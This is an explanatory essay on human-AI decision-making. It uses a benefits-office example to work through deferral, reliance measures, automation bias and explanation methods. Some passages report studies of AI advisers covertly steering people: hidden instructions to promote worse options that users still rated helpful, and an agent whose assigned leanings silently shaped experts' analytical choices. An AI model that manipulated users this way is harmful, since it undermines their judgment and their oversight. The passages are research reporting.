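where γ is the largest covariance between the two members' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *s* is the share of the variation in the person's own estimate that is error. If the errors are negatively correlated, γ is below zero and even a weakly informative AI is safe to use. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, to make up for it.

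Byun and Wilder compared the errors of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with those of human forecasters. The errors were positively correlated, at 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts that told the model, for example, to argue against the obvious answer or to correct likely human errors. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, and the combined forecast was then slightly better than the people's own. Newer models may differ, but prompting is evidently not a dependable way to make a model's errors differ from people's.

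People may also overlook how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, called correlation neglect. If the overlap is small enough, people always decide better with the AI's advice than without it. But when there is some overlap and the AI's precision passes a certain point, the AI alone does better than the advised person, because the person keeps adding their own errors.

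### Why no fixed rule is safe

These results depend on assumptions about how errors and confidence behave. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what a team can guarantee without those assumptions. Each member gives a probability that an applicant is eligible. Both members are calibrated, so 60% of the applicants a member rates at 60% are eligible. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into "grant" or "refuse", for example by averaging them or following the more confident member.

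Under the theorem's low standard, a rule must never be less accurate than the *worse* of the two members. Even so, the only rules that always meet it follow the same member every time, except when the other is completely certain. Any other way of combining the two will sometimes be less accurate than both.

A batch of 17 invented files, separate from the office's 1,000, shows how this happens.

| Files | Truth | Caseworker's probability of eligibility | AI's probability of eligibility |
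|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eligible | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | Not eligible | 60% | 0% |
| 12 | Not eligible | 0% | 20% |

Both members are calibrated. Three of the five people to whom the caseworker gives 60% are eligible, as are three of the fifteen to whom the AI gives 20%. The AI is more confident on the top row, since 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Following the more confident member therefore means refusing all three eligible people. Averaging the two estimates gives 40%, which leads to the same three refusals. The caseworker alone would make only two mistakes, by granting the two claims in the middle row, while the AI alone would make three.

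If we add a second batch with the caseworker's and the AI's columns swapped, each member alone makes five mistakes over the combined 34 files, and either rule makes six. Peng and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Wherever a rule goes against a member, they build a set of cases in which the rule does worse than that member and no better than the other, and then join the sets.

The AI's 20% is calibrated across all fifteen cases where it gives that probability, but not across the three where the caseworker gave 60%, since all three of those applicants are eligible. An office that had recorded both probabilities and whether each applicant was eligible would have noticed this and could grant such claims. Data on how the members behave jointly are therefore one way around the theorem. Independent errors are another, but an office can rarely count on them.

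The theorem rules out a guarantee, but teams can still succeed. It covers decisions between two options, scored by accuracy and made by a rule that uses only two numbers, whereas a caseworker can read the letter. Its exception suggests a workable design, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, the AI might decide and the caseworker overrule it only with proof, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income. The guarantee would not hold if the caseworker overruled the AI when only 95% sure.

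### Deferral in the benefits office

Suppose the office lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends the remaining applications to the caseworker without the AI's output. The AI is confident on 600 applications and right on 582 of them (97%). The caseworker takes the other 400 and is right on 300 (75%). Together they get 882 of the 1,000 right, or 88.2%.

The AI and the caseworker each do better on their share of the files than the other would. The AI alone gets 850 files right, but only 268 of those are among the 400 harder files (67%), where the caseworker gets 300 right. The caseworker alone gets 800 right, including 500 of the 600 easier files (83%), where the AI gets 582 right.

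| Way of deciding | Right decisions out of 1,000 | Decisions with no person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 800 | 0 |
| AI alone | 850 | 1,000 |
| Caseworker with advice, as in the example above | 860 | 0 |
| Deferral | 882 | 600 |
| Perfect choice in every disagreement | 950 | 0 |

This result depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the AI would get 85% of its 600 files right and the caseworker would get 80% of the other 400 right. Together they would make 830 correct decisions, fewer than the 850 the AI would make alone.

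The larger objection is that 600 people get a fully automated decision, which under the GDPR needs a law that authorises it with safeguards. Eighteen of those people get a wrong decision on a file that nobody in the office has read. Having a caseworker click "approve" on each decision would change little. The office could instead automate only the confident grants and have a person read every proposed refusal. Nobody would then be refused a benefit without a person reading the claim, but the office would save less labour, and people paid by mistake may later have to repay the money.

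### Learning when to defer

A rule based only on the AI's confidence ignores the caseworker's abilities. It hands over every file the AI finds hard, even those of a kind that caseworkers find harder still. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system both to answer and to decide who should answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective, which is to minimise the average over all cases of

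(1 − *r*) × [AI wrong] + *r* × [person wrong]

Here *r* is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it decides itself, and each bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule passes a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. If the AI estimates a 70% chance that its answer is right, and caseworkers get 65% of similar cases right, the AI should decide the case itself, even though both are often wrong.

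A count of mistakes is hard to minimise in training because each case scores either 0 or 1, so researchers use a smoother substitute. They add "defer" as a third possible answer beside "grant" and "refuse", and reward the system for deferring on training cases that the person got right.

Each training example needs the file, the correct answer, and the answer a person gave. The office therefore needs caseworkers to decide many files unaided and someone to review every one carefully. An ordinary archive contains files and decisions but seldom records whether the decisions were right.

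The standard method also assumes that people's performance stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system trained on radiologists' average performance would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many later. To address this, Mou and colleagues give the part of the system that decides when to defer a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right.

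In an image-labelling test, Mou and colleagues simulated a person whose accuracy followed that of a real annotator and dropped sharply after the thirtieth of 50 images. Accuracy was 90.4% with the standard method and 93.7% with the new one. Replaying the actual answers of three annotators gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. The experiments on chest X-rays and hate speech used only simulated experts, and Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the experts' availability change as well as their skill, as happens in an office when people go on leave.

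A system that adapts to the person it works with can measure that person's accuracy only on the cases it passes on. If it estimates that a caseworker is tired and stops sending files, it gets no data showing when the caseworker has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that a running record of a worker's mistakes could be used to monitor staff, and want its use restricted to deciding when to defer.

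Deferral may change how well the person performs. The 75% in the office example holds only if caseworkers do as well on a day of 400 hard files as they did when easy ones were mixed in. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, accuracy depends only on a case's place in the sequence, so the simulations can't test whether this is true.

### Agreeing with people where they are confident

The methods above take people's willingness to follow advice as given. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) treats it as dependent on the AI's past advice. In its model, people ignore the AI when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident.

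Suppose a caseworker is right in 90% of the cases they feel confident about and, when unsure, follows an AI's advice as often as it agreed with them in those confident cases. An AI that was always right in the confident cases would disagree with the caseworker in 10% of them, so the caseworker would follow its advice only 90% of the time when unsure. The caseworker would always follow an AI that copied their confident answers, including the mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that when agreeing in confident cases conflicts with being useful in the others, training a single model to agree more makes it less useful there.

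One approach is to train two models. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers where people are confident, and the complementary model learns to be correct where they are not. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence at that moment.

They tested this on pictures of dog breeds, which people find hard, and everyday objects, which they find easy. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Teams reached 69.1% with a standard AI, 70.9% with the best single model trained for teamwork, and 75.1% with the adaptive pair.

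But no person saw any of this advice. Amin and colleagues estimated people's accuracy and confidence from a pilot study of 500 images and calculated the team's decisions from their own model of reliance. The experiment therefore shows that the adaptive system works well if people behave as the model assumes. Trust plausibly falls when an AI contradicts a confident person, and earlier experiments support this. The model also assumes that confident people never listen to the AI and that agreement alone determines how much unsure people listen, which are much stronger assumptions.

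Part of the theory also assumes that, for a given true answer, the AI is no more likely to make a mistake when the person does. The office's figures violate this assumption slightly, and the forecasts Byun and Wilder studied violate it substantially. Amin and colleagues also stopped training each model at about human accuracy so that the person could still contribute. An office buying software would have no reason to do that.

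I would also hesitate to use the method on benefit claims. If caseworkers are confidently wrong about some type of claim, the aligned model learns to confirm their mistake. Caseworkers then trust the AI more without any evidence that it is right, and the applicant loses the only warning of the mistake, which would have been a disagreement between the caseworker and the AI.

Even by its own results, the system falls short of complementarity, because the simulated team did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The adaptive AI alone was right 82.6% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more than the team.

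## Measuring whether people rely on advice when they should

The advised caseworker's 860 correct decisions depend on an assumption about how the caseworker responds to advice, as do the results of Amin and colleagues' simulated teams. A real office has to measure this response. The easiest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. In the example it is 87%, because the caseworker and the AI agree on 750 files from the start, and the caseworker switches to the AI's answer on another 120.

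### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

The table compares five ways of responding to the same advice on the same 1,000 files.

| Response to the AI's advice | Switches when only the AI is right (150 files) | Keeps own answer when only the caseworker is right (100 files) | Final agreement with the AI | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 100 | 75% | 800 |
| Tosses a coin in each disagreement | 75 | 50 | 87.5% | 825 |
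| Always follows the AI | 150 | 0 | 100% | 850 |
| The caseworker in the example | 90 | 70 | 87% | 860 |
| Chooses perfectly | 150 | 100 | 90% | 950 |

The caseworker's agreement rate is almost the same as the coin-tosser's, and a perfect decision-maker would agree with the AI less often than someone who approves everything. Even with 120 switches, the team could get from 720 to 920 decisions right, depending on which answers the caseworker gave up. A manager's target for agreement, whether high or low, therefore has little connection to accuracy.

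Asking people whether the advice helped is no better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, where 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

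### Two rates that matter

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The same caseworker can do both, so a useful measure needs a number for each. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for these numbers, using only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

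Relative AI reliance, or the switching rate, is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to right advice. Relative self-reliance, or the holding rate, is the share in which a person who was right at first keeps that answer against wrong advice. For the caseworker, they are:

switching rate = 90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

holding rate = 70 / (70 + 30) = 70%

Together with the 700 cases that both got right, those 90 switches and 70 kept answers make up the team's 860 correct decisions.

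The two rates also show whether the caseworker can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who can't will switch equally often in both groups of files, so their rates will add up to 100%. This caseworker switches in 60% of the files where they should and in 30% of those where they shouldn't, so their rates are 60% and 70%, which add up to 130%. If they had made the same 120 switches at random, the team would have got about 824 decisions right, about 36 fewer than it did.

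### Obtaining a first answer

To calculate these rates, an evaluator needs the caseworker's own answer, the AI's advice, the final answer and the correct answer. Psychologists call a setup where a person answers, sees advice and answers again a judge-advisor system. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that the first answer lets evaluators distinguish people who relied on the advice from people who already agreed with it.

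When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker puts an applicant's chance of being eligible at 70%, sees the AI's estimate of 35% and settles on 56%. The weight of advice is (56 − 70) / (35 − 70) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. Like the agreement rate, this measure does not account for whether the advice was good.

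Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe. A caseworker who has to type "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the label must at least look at the file, which might improve the final decision. But they might then defend their first answer even when it is wrong. The rates may therefore not hold once the office goes back to showing the label and the file together.

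An evaluator can get round this by leaving a long gap between the two answers, so that people are less likely to remember the first. Another option is to ask for first answers on a random half of the files and compare the accuracy of the final decisions between the two halves. If the accuracy differs, asking for a first answer affected the final decisions.

### Too little reliance or the wrong reliance

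Both rates depend on hindsight. If the AI is right on 95% of some type of file, a caseworker with no contrary evidence should follow it on all of them, yet the usual scoring counts following it on the other 5% as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a resulting contradiction. If a team does better than the person but worse than the AI, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But researchers often find that most of the accuracy lost in such teams comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

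Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For the caseworker, this is 120 / 250 = 48%. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker gets 950 cases right and follows the AI in 60% of disagreements. The baseline is 850, the result of always following the better member. There are thus 100 extra correct decisions to be had from working together. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 48% of the time would make all 120 switches on files where the AI is right, and get 920 cases right. The caseworker's loss therefore has two parts:

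reliance loss = (950 − 920) / 100 = 30%

discrimination loss = (920 − 860) / 100 = 60%

The team achieves the remaining 10%. The caseworker relies on the AI too little by this definition, but relying on it in the wrong cases causes more of the loss.

Telling the caseworker to trust the AI more would not be enough to recover the 30%, because they would also need to know when to accept its advice. They overruled the AI in 130 cases, and it was right in only 60 of them. If they accepted its advice in 30 of those 130 cases, chosen at random, they would gain about 14 correct decisions and lose about 16.

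The figure of 950 is also optimistic, because a file may not contain enough information to show who is right. Guo and colleagues calculate an optimistic upper bound by assuming the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome of every case in an experiment. They calculate a more cautious lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking the resulting rule on data they have held back. An office could do something similar with its files, grouping them by, say, type of claim and whether the applicant attached a letter.

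Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the avoidable loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so a general warning against trusting it would not have addressed most of the problem. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. Training in appropriate reliance therefore could not have made those teams much better than the AI alone.

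### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as refusing an eligible applicant because the label is red. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as never opening the letter about the lost job. The switching and holding rates measure errors of commission much better than errors of omission.

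Medical research had found errors of commission before the current generation of AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment involved 28 people who work in pathology, including 25 pathologists. Most had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which made substantial errors on about half of them. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing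 requires at least that share of tumour cells.

Participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of the 560 assessments. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 29 cases and a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These switches did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI reduced the mean error of participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

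The paper's 7% automation bias rate comes from the 38 cases. It looks reassuringly low because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the office caseworker's rate would be 3%, although they abandon 30% of their correct answers that the AI contradicts. The pathologists must also have abandoned more than 7% of theirs. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without advice, since someone who estimates 27% one day may estimate 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

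Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, as there were 19 with the limit and 19 without it. Their mean size rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general is stronger. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown differs from the usual source of pressure in a hospital, which is too many cases. Too many cases are also the usual source of pressure in a benefits office.

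It is less clear that expertise protects people. More experienced participants in the pathology experiment relied on the AI somewhat less. But The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected difficult cancers less well with computer assistance. The magazine also describes estate agents whose valuations moved towards a manipulated asking price as much as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

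### Measuring deference when no answer is right

Many official decisions have no single right answer. If an applicant left a job to care for a parent, two competent caseworkers might disagree about whether this was a "good reason". An evaluator cannot calculate a switching rate for such cases, but can still measure the AI's influence by randomising its advice. A coin toss determines which of two defensible answers the AI recommends. The evaluator then compares how often people choose "grant" when the AI recommends it and when the AI recommends "refuse". If the figures are 70% and 40%, the AI's advice changed the share of "grant" decisions by 30 percentage points, whichever answer is better. An office should do this with invented or closed files, so that the random advice does not affect real applicants.

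In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a trial of this kind. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the common assumption that an agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test this assumption, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates a programme's effects. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study invented data about a farming cooperative's advisory service and recommend whether to expand or end it.

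Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions the task required, each with two reasonable options. Analysts had to choose whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare changes over time or adjusted levels, assess all members or only the enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. A coin toss set which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

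The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the other, so the agent's leaning had an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the coin flip matched that choice half the time.

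The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its four earlier leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but there is a plausible mechanism. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and that each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several points. An agent could therefore affect the recommendation by influencing the choice of method, without arguing for a conclusion.

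Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A benefits office that kept only its caseworkers' written reasons could therefore have almost no record of the AI's influence.

However, the analysts were not necessarily wrong to follow the agent, because both options were defensible. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and someone with no strong view can reasonably accept a competent colleague's suggestion. It is difficult to attribute switching to a lack of opinion when analysts had already taken a side. They switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

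KIberblick describes several limits of the trial. The analysts worked on a single artificial task in an unfamiliar field, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to argue for one side, which a normal agent might do less insistently. But when they ran the agent without assigned leanings, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, such an agent would push every analyst in the same direction, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

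Analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that 6% of analyses made with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those made without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The group without the agent consisted of only 11 people who had chosen to work that way, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. An agent can plausibly prevent coding mistakes and still leave its user less able to notice a bad choice of method.

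### Remedies for over-reliance

An office should judge any remedy by both rates. Suppose a new procedure makes the caseworker more stubborn, raising the holding rate from 70% to 80% and lowering the switching rate from 60% to 50%. The team would then get 700 + 75 + 80 = 855 cases right, five fewer than before, because there are more cases where only the AI is right than cases where only the caseworker is. Yet the office could truthfully report that it had reduced automation bias by a third, since the caseworker now abandons 20 right answers instead of 30.

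Requiring people to decide before they see the advice is the most familiar remedy, but the evidence for it here is weak. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others saw it only after making their own. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined because the best achievable performance also differed between the groups. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts switched when the agent disagreed, even though they had already taken a side. The strongest reason to collect first answers, at least on a sample of files, may be that the office needs them to calculate its two rates.

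Delaying the advice is meant to give people time to think. The pathology experiment offers some indirect support for this, since participants relied on the AI less when they had no time limit. But they changed right answers to wrong ones just as often as they did with a limit, so extra time alone may not prevent that mistake. A delay also doesn't reduce a caseworker's caseload, so a caseworker with a daily target may spend a 30-second delay on another file.

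Training with feedback has a better rationale, because it can directly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with 100 participants, in which learning played an important part in appropriate reliance on advice. But if caseworkers learn only that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, the sensible response is to follow it every time, which gives 850 correct decisions instead of 860. They need to practise on files where they and the AI disagreed, and then see the right answer and the fact that settled it. They might then notice, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when an applicant's job has just ended. An office can build a set of practice files only from those it has reviewed carefully, and it should test caseworkers on new files after the training.

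Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents either make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. The first idea addresses a problem in their trial, where the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, but they have not tested it. It seems most suitable for questions with no right answer. On the 150 files where only the AI is right, a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could lower the switching rate. The AI can also argue only from the information it has, so its case for granting the benefit would leave out the letter about the lost job, which may be the applicant's best argument.

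## Choosing what explanation to show

An AI's case for granting or refusing a benefit is one of several kinds of explanation that software can produce. The best choice depends on who will read it and what they have to do next. The caseworker has a few minutes to judge whether the AI is right to recommend refusal in this particular case. The applicant, who may have a legal right to an explanation, needs to know which facts counted against them so they can correct a mistake or appeal. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves across all 1,000 files, for instance whether it penalises people for having claimed before.

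The need for explanation also depends on the decision and the person making it. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse saw less need for an explanation when software allocates a bed than when it helps diagnose what could be pneumonia or another lung disease. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than experienced colleagues did.

### How the main kinds work

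Suppose an applicant has payslips showing 1,900 euros a month, three previous claims and a household of typical size. The file also contains the letter about the lost job, which the AI never received. The model estimates a 35% probability that the applicant is eligible. The software recommends "grant" only at 50% or above, so the caseworker sees "refuse".

Feature attribution divides an output among the input fields. The best-known version uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from a typical applicant, for whom this model outputs 80%, and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time. Household size makes no difference here, so only two fields matter.

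| Income | Earlier claims | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 80% |
| Applicant's | Typical | 55% |
| Typical | Applicant's | 80% |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 35% |

Swapping in the income first lowers the output by 25 points, while swapping it in second lowers it by 45. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so income's value is −35. Swapping in earlier claims lowers the output by 0 points first and 20 second, so their value is −10. The two values add up to −45, the full change from 80% to 35%.

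With many fields there are too many orders to try, so software often estimates the average. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered versions of the case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that such methods only approximate the model's reasoning. But even the exact values above can mislead. With a typical number of earlier claims, this applicant would have scored 55% and got "grant", yet a caseworker who sees "earlier claims: −10" will probably think they hardly mattered. The −10 is an average over one situation in which earlier claims make no difference and another in which they decide the case.

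A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. To find one, the software lowers the income in steps and reruns the model, which gives 44% at 1,800 euros and 52% at 1,700. An income 200 euros lower would therefore have made the model recommend "grant". Fewer earlier claims would have done the same, and whoever designs the screen decides which of the two to show. An applicant may also mistake a counterfactual for advice, even though the law determines who is eligible and the supplier may change the model before the applicant reapplies.

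The software can also show similar past cases, which requires a measure of distance. Suppose it counts a difference of 100 euros in income, or of one earlier claim, as 1. Case A, with an income 50 euros lower, is at distance 0.5, case B, with one claim fewer, is at 1, and case C, with an income 200 euros higher, is at 2. If the screen shows the two nearest cases, the caseworker sees A and B, both refusals. If the designer instead counts 500 euros as 1, case C moves to distance 0.4 and replaces B. Case C was granted because the applicant had just lost a job, so the caseworker sees the relevant precedent only under the second choice of units. The model may not have used any of these cases to reach its 35%.

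A model's stated confidence is the simplest thing to show, and an office can check whether it is calibrated by counting how many applicants with each score are eligible. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated until someone corrects their scores. Even a calibrated 35% chance of eligibility is only an average over all applicants with that score, and those among them who have just lost a job may nearly all be eligible.

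Finally, a language model can write a rationale, such as "The applicant's income is too high for a household of this size." This is easy to read and sounds like something a colleague would write, but it leaves out the earlier claims, without which the same income would have led to "grant". Even if the language model made the prediction itself, its rationale may not describe how. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, give its answer first and then explain it, for an experiment discussed below. By changing only the final instruction, they obtained neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of largely the same predictions. A caseworker can therefore learn little about how good a prediction is from how convincing its rationale is.

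### Making the advice cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their maze example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person can either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI highlights a film review's praise for the special effects and concludes that the review is positive, although the reviewer ends up calling the film terrible. The highlights are a credible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which the person then wrongly rejects. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

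Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, so it illustrates the argument better than it tests it.

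*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. The studies tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking takes about as much work as doing the task. Participants chose one of four exits from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some groups, the AI also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

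In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers (overreliance). In the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

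A benefit recommendation can be wrong without any visible sign of it. In the case above, the income figure matches the payslip, and income did count most. Nothing in the list of contributions looks wrong, because the mistake comes from information the AI never received. A more useful screen would link "income: 1,900 euros" to the payslip and add "documents not read: one letter". The caseworker could check both in a minute. This would still verify the recommendation only partially, since a correct income figure does not establish that nothing else matters.

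Once the letter is open, the counterfactual becomes useful too. An income 200 euros lower would have led to "grant", and someone who has lost their job has probably lost more than that. However, people may not make this connection unaided. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which an AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation worth more, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was unreliable. Yet the price participants would pay fell by 25.6%. When the experimenter took them through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7% instead.

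In Chan's main experiment, roughly 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores for two borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to avoid the explanation when it might involve race and gender. If an office puts the explanation behind a button, many caseworkers will probably not press it.

### Whether the explanation has to be true to the model

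An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. If a rationale quotes the line of the regulations that settles the claim, the caseworker can check it, however the model reached its output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adds that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, and people still rely on those explanations.

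This is persuasive for the caseworker but not for the other two readers. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises earlier claims can't find out from a rationale that omits them. An applicant may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful reason than with none. If the letter mentions only income, they will dispute the income in their appeal and leave unchallenged the earlier claims that changed the outcome.

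### When reliance rises and accuracy does not

Suppose the office adds written rationales to its screen. The caseworker now accepts the AI's advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Switches when only the AI is right (150 files)** | 90 | 120 |
| **Keeps own answer when only the caseworker is right (100 files)** | 70 | 40 |
| **Final agreement with the AI** | 87% | 93% |
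| **Right decisions** | 860 | 860 |

The caseworker switches 60 more answers, correcting 30 mistakes and creating 30. Switching 60 of the previously kept answers at random would have corrected about 28 mistakes, so the rationales barely helped the caseworker judge which advice to trust. A manager who looked only at the 30 extra corrections would think the rationales had worked.

Early research often missed this problem because the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's answers and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally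 good. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions.

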